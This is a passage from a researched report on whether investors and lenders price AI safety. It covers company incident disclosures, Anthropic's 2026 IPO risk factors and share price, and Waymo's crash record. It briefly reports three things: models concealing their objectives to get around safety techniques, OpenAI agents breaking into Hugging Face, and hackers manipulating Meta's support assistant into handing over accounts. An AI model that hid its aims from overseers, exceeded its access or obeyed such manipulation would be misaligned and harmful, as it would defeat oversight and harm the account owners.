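Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Allmendinger and colleagues, who studied more incidents with a different method, found that companies themselves reported 1.7% of them.

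Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or brought them before a court or regulator. The property website Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Chincholikar and Chawla found no specific disclosure for any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error. Seven cases were too few for them to tell whether companies were more likely to disclose more severe incidents.

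This does not prove that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial, and companies might have discussed some of them on earnings calls or their websites, which the study did not cover. But an investor who relied on the filings could not have put together a full list of the publicly reported failures, let alone learned of any that the press had missed.

Meta's 2026 filings show how little a company's risk disclosures can change after an incident. In January, Meta wrote that its AI projects "may introduce" new security risks. From April 17, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. In its quarterly report of April 30, Meta wrote that its AI projects "have introduced" such risks and added users of AI agents to those it described as exposed. It did not mention the attacks, though it may not have known their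 extent by then.

### Do harms to others reach investors in the end?

Some harms from AI have consequences for the company responsible. A court approved a $650 million settlement over Facebook's use of face recognition in Illinois, and eight months later Meta shut the feature down. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023. Companies disclose the risk of harms whose victims can complain, sue or leave, such as privacy violations, far more often than the risk of harm to society at large. Defenders of financial materiality would predict this pattern.

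But much of the cost of harm does not reach shareholders. Suppose a company's AI does $1 billion of harm to strangers, and there is a 10% chance that the company will have to pay for all of it in ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, the harm costs shareholders about $46 million today. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is less than 0.002% of its value, and no reasonable investor would care. Fraud is a real example. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scammers using a company's AI or advertising system, with the victims bearing most of the cost.

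Allmendinger and colleagues could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. An undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or it may have caused a loss that the company hid. If companies are hiding losses, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would help investors price shares more accurately. If most undisclosed incidents cost the company nothing, fuller disclosure would not by itself lower the share price. Companies disclosed system failures at a high rate but almost never disclosed social harms. This pattern fits harm that cost companies nothing better than it fits hidden losses, though a few of the undisclosed incidents could still have been costly.

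The researchers therefore favour double materiality or penalties that make harm to others costly for the company. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for practices it prohibits. A company with €100 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to €7 billion, which its investors would want to know about. Double materiality would work less directly, by informing regulators, customers and courts, who could then make the company pay.

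### What happened when mines had to report

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from American mining. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) describes a rule that requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include safety violations, penalties and deaths in their regular filings, and to file an 8-K when they receive certain safety orders from the mine inspectorate. This information was already public, so the rule mainly put it where investors would see it.

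Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at mines whose owners had to follow the rule, relative to mines whose owners did not. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, cites a working paper on 151 mine owners that found a 13% fall in injuries. Christensen and colleagues also found signs that productivity declined, probably because of the extra safety.

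Investors did react. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, reports that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an order about imminent danger. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million, enough to pay for a good deal of prevention. Raji and Buolamwini found a similar response to publicity outside the stock market. After an independent audit publicised how unequally commercial AI systems performed for different groups, the providers narrowed the gaps.

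Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI companies. When a mine inspector issues an order, the owner must make the filing and doesn't have to decide whether the order is material. Investors can also compare mines by their injuries and citations. AI developers have no comparable inspectors and no agreed unit for counting failures.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and major outages. The proposal is based on a 2023 rule that requires companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. Prompt reports would also give researchers reliable dates for AI incidents, which studies of share-price reactions now lack. The SEC has so far declined to write disclosure rules specifically for AI. Even if it adopted the proposal, companies would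 still decide what was material, and could leave out a harm that cost their shareholders nothing. A rule closer to the one for mines would list the events that companies must report, whether or not shareholders lost money.

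## How did markets price Anthropic, which warned investors of catastrophe?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, less than four weeks after the company warned buyers that its technology might be catastrophic. Lenders had started to price its debt in June. If investors took the warning seriously, it should have affected the share price, the interest rate on its debt, or both.

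### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for buyers, before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Alongside the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

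Some of the warnings are much more specific than the boilerplate in most companies' filings. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model pursuing aims its developers did not intend could undermine that work or plant flaws in later models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor who believed this would expect future safety tests to be weaker evidence than present ones. Anthropic added that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst case.

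Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they were too mild. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both judgments can be right, because the warnings are extreme compared with other prospectuses but mild compared with the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

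A prospectus is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company is. Buyers can sue over a material omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them, so its lawyers will favour including a warning whatever the true level of risk. The people selling the shares want to reassure buyers, and the final wording reflects both pressures.

Anthropic also presented safety as a selling point, claiming that it attracts business customers. But according to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. For a shareholder, the announcement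 was both a safety warning and a promise of greater capability. Even if the shares had been trading, a rise that day could have meant either that investors ignored the danger or that they thought the extra capability outweighed it.

### Who would decide to delay a model

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters but no right to profits.

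Investors had worried about this structure before they saw the details. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit against humanity's benefit could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for governance optionality but thought the prospectus could move that score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. It wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the Trust would keep its status, and the prospectus confirmed both. If governance still had the 20% weight that PitchBook gave it in March, moving from one end of the range to the other would change the total score by 0.6 points.

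The Trust is weaker than its power over the board suggests. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the Trust picks four of the seven directors, but that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, said this might happen if the Trust wanted to hold back a powerful model for a couple of months of extra tests and the founders and employees allied against it.

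Anthropic's founders and employees would have money at stake in a decision to delay a model. Each founder's holding was worth over $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very unequal. A delay that took 5% off the share price would cost an employee with the average holding $2.2 million. Amodei replied to such concerns on the day of the listing, promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Investors can't yet check that promise, because Anthropic has not had to delay a major model while its shares were trading.

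### Falling expectations

In early September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading at about 60%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A $2 trillion valuation would have been 42.6 times the annualised revenue the company had reported in May. Its last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, or 20.5 times that revenue.

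Sales growth then slowed. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About $11.5 billion of that came in the second quarter, leaving $4.8 billion for the first, so revenue grew by around 140% between the two. In the third quarter it rose 48%, to $17.0 billion. That would be fast growth for most companies, but investors who value a company at 40 times revenue are assuming years of extraordinary growth.

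Costs also rose. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Investors can learn little from the much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, because most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic's rising value had made notes it had issued more expensive. Mowshowitz calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

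When Anthropic told investors about its slower growth in October, its expected value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had been doing worse than rivals' models for a while. If he is right, investors had already lowered their valuation of the company because it had fallen behind in practical capability, months after valuing it at nearly $1 trillion for getting ahead.

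Other bad news came in November. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to investors' unease about debt and spending on data centres, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and the election of lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. He puts the warning of catastrophe at the top of the risks to shareholders but does not give it as a reason for the lower valuation.

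### The sale and the first two weeks

Anthropic's warnings evidently did not stop it from finding buyers. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold them at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, which implies sales of about 980 million shares. The previous IPO record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion from a private sale.

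Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day. Five days later, the shares closed at $81.91, below the $83 IPO price, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The price then recovered quickly.

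| Date | Price | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | $70 to $78 | Range in the amended filing |
| Before trading | $83 | Price in the offering |
| November 19 | $111.50 | First trade |
| November 19 | $97.17 | Close |
| November 24 | $81.91 | Close, after a low of $75.61 |
| Week of November 23 | $73.85 | Lowest price that week |
| November 30 | $106.45 | Close |
| December 3 | $123.18 | Highest price that day |

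Reports of Anthropic's total value at the first close differ. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion, while Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives about $1.76 trillion. At $97.17 a share, the first figure implies 13.4 billion shares and the second 18.1 billion. The larger share count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. The choice of share count affects how large a shortfall fear of catastrophe might explain, because the valuation was 35% below the expected $2 trillion by the first count and 12% below it by the second.

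*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive. The recovery is hard to attribute to any one cause. The shares rose 15.9% on November 30, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) links the rebound to a debate about the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. That day Anthropic also published new cryptography results found by one of its internal models. The shares had already risen by more than 10% in the previous session, so investors' response to this demonstration of capability cannot explain the whole recovery.

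Anthropic's shares hit a record high on December 3 as investors weighed the cryptography news along with US agencies' assurance that it posed no immediate threat to systems in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Investors again received evidence of capability and reassurance about harm at the same time.

An event study can't yet separate these influences, because two weeks of trading are too few to show how Anthropic's shares usually move with the market. Only the 980 million shares sold in the offering are on the market, 5% to 7% of the total, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts can set the price. Investors who think Anthropic is too dangerous to own can stay away, but their opinion will hardly affect the price if enough other buyers remain.

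### What lenders and rating agencies examined

Anthropic's first known credit rating came in June from Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. KBRA rated it BB+, a "junk" grade one step below investment grade, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), which relays documents that the Financial Times obtained. Companies with investment-grade ratings can borrow more cheaply and from more lenders, such as life insurers and pension funds.

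KBRA issued the rating for a $35 billion deal to finance chips. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, but about $4.4 billion of junior debt exposed lenders to the risk that Anthropic would default. The guaranteed debt paid 5.75% and the junior debt about 8.5%. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, the extra 2.75 points would cover a default risk of about 4.6% a year (2.75 divided by 0.6). Lenders' actual estimate of the risk was probably lower, because they also charge for uncertainty and for debt that is hard to resell. A 0.5% yearly chance of an AI accident that bankrupted Anthropic would account for 0.3 of the 2.75 points, but nobody outside the deal can tell whether lenders included such a risk.

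Safety seems to have had little influence on KBRA's rating, judging by the information the agency worked from. KBRA received Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and second-quarter forecast, but its analysts had to estimate free cash flow. It wasn't given the detailed terms of up to $42 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic might issue to pay for leased chips. It used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. KBRA had not made the rating public, so regulation or safety could have affected that score, but nothing in the press accounts indicates that either did.

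In September, banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the three large rating agencies for quick investment-grade ratings (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*). The banks acknowledged that the technology changes fast and costs a great deal to develop, but argued that revenue growth, cash reserves and strong demand made up for this, according to 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*. That account of their case does not mention evidence of safe behaviour, which the banks had every reason to cite if they thought it would help persuade a rating agency.

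Lenders became less optimistic as the listing approached. The investment firm Blackstone had expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating, but by late October it was telling investors that the company might not, the Financial Times reported in a story relayed by EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). Banks were meanwhile arranging another $60 billion for chips, including $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). If that junior debt also cost 2.75 percentage points more than guaranteed debt, the extra cost would be about $500 million a year.

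Four days after the listing, fund managers still expected a junk rating of BB, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). No rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch had been reported by then. The managers were worried about Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $900.9 billion and run to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can afford that, because it had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and raised over $100 billion from the two share sales. But its ability to pay the remaining $830 billion depends on sales it has yet to make.

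Safety could still affect a rating through those sales. An accident that drove away customers, or a law that delayed new models, would make the commitments harder to meet. Anthropic itself warned of one such risk, that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases. A rating agency that considered these risks would still be assessing only the company's own losses.

### Three ways to read the share price

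Investors may have ignored the risk of catastrophe, marked the shares down for it, or paid extra because they trust Anthropic to be careful. The price combines these effects, and different combinations can produce the same price. The figures below are invented, except for the $1.3 trillion.

| Reading | Business alone | Added for safety reputation | Taken off for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
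| Investors ignored the risk | $1.3tn | none | none | $1.3tn |
| Investors discounted it | $1.6tn | none | $0.3tn | $1.3tn |
| Investors paid for the reputation | $1.1tn | $0.2tn | none | $1.3tn |
| They did both | $1.4tn | $0.2tn | $0.3tn | $1.3tn |

To choose between the rows, an analyst would need to know what the business alone was worth. But even using the smaller share count, the market's valuation of the whole company rose from about $1.0 trillion at its late-November low to $1.65 trillion at its December 3 high, a larger change than any adjustment in the table.

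A small risk of ruin could justify a large discount. A standard formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is

value = C / (r − g + h)

where C is next year's profit, r is the return investors require, g is the growth rate and h is the yearly chance of an event that makes the shares worthless. With r at 10%, g at 6% and no risk of ruin, the company is worth 25 times its profit. A 1% yearly risk of ruin reduces that to 20 times, a fall of a fifth. This applies only to disasters that investors survive. Since they have no financial reason to mark shares down for extinction, an investor who fully accepted Amodei's estimate might pay the same price as one who had never read the prospectus.

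The best evidence for the first reading is that the people explaining the price talked about growth, debt and model quality. Yet Amodei had been warning of catastrophe for years, so buyers may have allowed for that risk long before October. The timing of Anthropic's disclosures doesn't help much either, because the company added new text on AI safety to the same November amendment that revealed its third-quarter loss, and it announced that it had met its threshold nine days before anyone could trade the shares.

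The gap between the expected $2 trillion and the first day's $1.3 trillion is weak evidence for the second reading. Slower growth and a poor market for technology shares could account for all of it, and most of it disappears on the larger share count. The shares then passed $110 again without any reported change in the danger, which suggests that fear of catastrophe had not been holding them down.

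The third reading holds only if investors believe in Anthropic's reputation, which some safety researchers no longer do. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. Nolan's account of the split came out on a Saturday, and the shares rose 15.9% the following Monday. The split was already known by then, but investors do not seem to have put much value on the campaigners' approval.

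Investors could still value Anthropic's reputation among customers. Anthropic claims that businesses choose Claude because they trust it. If so, the benefit shows up in revenue, as in Tsoy's model, and comparing company valuations per dollar of revenue would miss it.

### What OpenAI's valuation adds

OpenAI is the obvious comparison because it sells similar products and has a weaker reputation for caution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in late May to become the most valuable AI start-up. This was three months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal did not prevent the higher valuation. The refusal may not have caused it either, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second.

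Judging by forecasts, investors seem to have valued OpenAI and Anthropic about equally. By October they expected OpenAI to be worth more than $2 trillion when it listed, according to 许, although they had known for almost three months that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That forecast apparently put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, whose market price was $1.3 trillion. If investors were paying a premium for caution, other differences between the companies would have had to outweigh it. But traders had once forecast $2 trillion for Anthropic too, and OpenAI's figure might have shrunk in the same way.

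Price per dollar of revenue does not clearly support a safety premium either. In July, investors were paying more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI than for Anthropic, and adjusting for differences in accounting removed most of the gap but did not reverse it. If investors were paying extra for safety, Anthropic's figure should have been higher than OpenAI's, unless they valued some advantage of OpenAI's even more.

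Daily prices for both companies would allow a better test. Suppose one of OpenAI's models caused an accident, and OpenAI's shares fell 6% while the rest of the technology sector didn't move. If Anthropic's shares also fell 6%, investors would be treating the accident as a problem for all AI developers. If Anthropic's rose 2%, investors would be expecting customers or regulators to favour the company they thought more careful. General news about chips or interest rates would affect both companies and largely cancel out. OpenAI filed its preliminary paperwork in June, shortly after Anthropic, but Sam Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans to list.

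## When has evidence of safe behaviour been worth money?

Self-driving taxis provide the strongest evidence that safety can be worth money. Two American companies, Cruise and Waymo, ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same regulators. Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, lost its California permit after an accident in 2023 and later lost its funding. Waymo, owned mainly by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes detailed crash data, and investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026.

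### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits. The DMV called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied.

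Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. Reuters reported that the share price used in Cruise's employee stock plan fell by more than half from one quarter to the next. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident may not have been the only reason.

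Cruise had published safety figures too, showing fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. But a million miles is too few to learn much about serious injuries, since human drivers would be in only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance on city streets. The figures also didn't show what a car would do with a person trapped underneath it.

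### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
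| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury, where human drivers would have had 58. The cars improved least on human drivers in rear-end collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes.

Outsiders can check much of this. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and the company lists the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. The comparison with human drivers involves some judgment. For example, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to compensate. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crashes would still be about 74% lower.

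Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it did better. Waymo has only just driven that far. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026): Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles come from versions it no longer uses.

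Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, helped Waymo compare its liability claims (demands for compensation after a crash) with those of human drivers. Claims are a useful second source because the people making them have no reason to make Waymo look good, and because they give a rough idea of who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers (Waymo, 2024). The human figures came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

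*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% against the latest cars with driver-assistance features, which are a tougher comparison. The injury figure is imprecise because Waymo had only two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

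### Did the record raise Waymo's price?

The venture firm Sequoia, which co-led Waymo's February round, says in *Partnering with Waymo to Reshape how the World Moves* that it studied the safety data and rode in the cars. None of PitchBook's five measures for AI developers would have required that. But Sequoia was promoting its own investment, and it also cited 15 million paid rides in 2025 and a $7 trillion transport market. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion raised, so outside investors had limited influence on the round.

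Revenue growth can explain the whole rise in Waymo's valuation. The research firm Sacra puts Waymo's value at just over $45 billion in October 2024 and its annualised revenue at about $125 million at the end of that year. By February 2026, revenue had reached $355 million. Investors valued Waymo at about 360 times revenue in late 2024 and 355 times in February 2026.

Between those dates, the evidence of safety grew a great deal, as Waymo published the larger Swiss Re study and passed 127 million driverless miles. If investors had been paying separately for that evidence, we might expect the multiple to have risen. There could still be a premium that these figures don't show, because multiples usually fall as a young company grows, and Sacra's revenue figures are estimates.

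Waymo's first loan, of $5 billion in October 2026, did not come on especially generous terms. The interest rate was reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*), which adds about $260 million a year to the cost. Whatever lenders thought of Waymo's crash record, they had good reason to worry about being repaid, because the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

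Passengers seem willing to pay more for a Waymo. The price-comparison company Obi found in spring 2025 that an average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 with Waymo, $16 with Uber and $14 with Lyft. Some passengers may have been paying for safety, but others may have wanted privacy or a ride in a driverless car.

Waymo's safety record most clearly benefits the company by helping it keep its permission to operate. Suppose Waymo would be worth $200 billion if regulators let it keep expanding and $20 billion if they didn't. Evidence that raised the chance of permission from 50% to 60% would add $18 billion to its expected value, more than the company raised in February. Investors would pay for that evidence even if they cared only about growth. Once regulators were satisfied, though, more evidence would add little value.

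### The freeway ban

A regulator can also fault a company with an excellent average record. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's DMV declared the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its cars from the state's freeways.

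After a series of incidents, Waymo is banned from California freeways until it shows that its cars can handle hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo told Sataua that there were no injuries or collisions. It still stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, though the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This was the second such pause of the year. Waymo made corrections after similar incidents in May, but they evidently did not fix the problem.

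The crash figures could not have settled the dispute, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. The figures also count injuries and airbag deployments, and these incidents involved neither. The DMV wanted evidence about edge cases, but Waymo's best evidence covered ordinary driving on city streets.

Investors seem to have taken the ban calmly. Three weeks later, Waymo was discussing a sale of about $500 million of employees' shares at a valuation of around $140 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026). That valuation was 11% above February's, though the talks were at an early stage. Cruise had lost all its driverless service in California, but Waymo could still provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, so the ban threatened only part of its business.

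### Tesla

Tesla shows that a company can attract investors without much public safety data. At the end of 2025 it was worth about $1.5 trillion, nearly 12 times Waymo's valuation a month later. Tesla's value was also more than 300 times its annual profit, which makes sense only if investors expected large new businesses, such as robotaxis and humanoid robots. Its robotaxi service had started in Austin only that June, with a Tesla employee in each car.

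Tesla has published its own figures on crashes involving its driver-assistance system, but it has asked the federal regulator to keep descriptions of individual crashes confidential, so outsiders can't examine its record as closely as they can Waymo's. Tesla warned investors about deaths and injuries more openly than most companies in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, but such warnings don't provide a crash rate.

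The comparison is not a fair test of whether investors value safety data, because Tesla also sells cars and batteries and has millions of vehicles that it hopes to make driverless. Investors may also expect regulators to demand the missing evidence before Tesla can expand, but if so, they have been willing to pay long before seeing it.

### Why robotaxis are a favourable case

Crashes are easy to count because they leave damaged cars, injured people and official reports. Decades of human driving provide a benchmark. Crashes are also fairly easy to attribute, because Waymo owns and operates the cars and has sensor recordings of what happened. But if a chatbot helps someone commit fraud, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and the developer can blame the user.

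Crashes are also common enough to measure. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a company would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it did better. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about a month. Testers have no comparable way to measure the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe.

Waymo also needs a regulator's permission to operate, so its owners have a financial reason to care about the safety of pedestrians and other drivers. No American agency licenses chatbots, so although a developer might be sued after an accident, it doesn't have to convince an official each year that its models are safe enough to stay on the market.

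The favourable conditions do not hold for every risk from driverless cars. A faulty update or a hacker could make thousands of cars fail at once, and data from millions of miles of ordinary driving would be of little help in predicting such a failure.

### What business customers will pay for

Business customers might also reward safety, as Tsoy's model predicts. An AI system's mistakes can cost them money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The sum was small, but an airline whose chatbot often made such mistakes would have reason to pay for a more reliable one.

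A customer has much less reason to pay to prevent harm to other people than to prevent its own losses. Suppose a bank uses an AI model for a million requests a year. A more reliable model that made 10,000 fewer mistakes, each costing the bank $15 to fix, would be worth an extra $150,000 a year to the bank. Suppose a safer model would instead remove a one-in-10-million chance per request of a security failure that did $10 million of harm to strangers. That would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year. But if the bank had only a 5% chance of having to pay for such a failure, the safer model would be worth an extra $50,000 a year to it.

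Researchers could measure how much extra buyers would pay for accuracy and for lower risk to outsiders by asking them to choose between models that varied in price, accuracy and independently tested risk. Direct evidence of this kind is scarce for AI. The nearest is a study of internet-connected household devices by Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*. In a choice experiment, British consumers were willing to pay more for devices with a security label. But these were hypothetical purchases by consumers, and the security would have protected the buyers themselves.

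Anthropic's claim that businesses choose Claude because they trust it is harder to interpret, because "trust" could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, keeps data private or is less likely to harm people outside the business. A business that pays for accuracy and privacy may also get some protection for outsiders, since the same training can improve all three. But it would have no reason to pay for safety work that benefited only outsiders.

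Procurement rules can make evidence of safe behaviour worth money. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before using it. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not meet its minimum standards, unless they granted a waiver. Such a rule works somewhat like Waymo's permit, because a company without the evidence may lose a sale to the government. The rule's effect depends on how strictly agencies apply it and how readily they grant waivers.

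### When a safety commitment lost a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a safety commitment costing an AI company business. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract because it set limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government would accept no restrictions on military use. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. This can keep a company's products out of other contractors' defence work, so it could cost Anthropic far more than the contract.

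Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to give way. Other customers could therefore take its limits more seriously than published principles, though nobody has shown that they bought more as a result.

It is also unclear how much of the punishment was for the limits themselves, since OpenAI's Pentagon agreement had much the same ones, by Rolfes's account. The government may have objected more to Anthropic's public resistance, or to how Anthropic wanted to enforce the limits. A promise about how customers may use a model is also not evidence of how the model behaves, so the case reveals little about what the Pentagon would pay for a model that made fewer dangerous errors.

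The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that a powerful customer may want the opposite of what a safety regulator wants. The Pentagon, which could exclude Anthropic, demanded fewer limits on its models, whereas California's DMV, which could stop Waymo's cars, demanded proof that they were safe.

The courts have so far divided over the government's two designations, which rested on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert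 Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Unless the court reverses it, other developers that sell to the military will have to consider the same cost before setting their own limits.

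## What do ratings of AI models and companies measure, and do investors use them?

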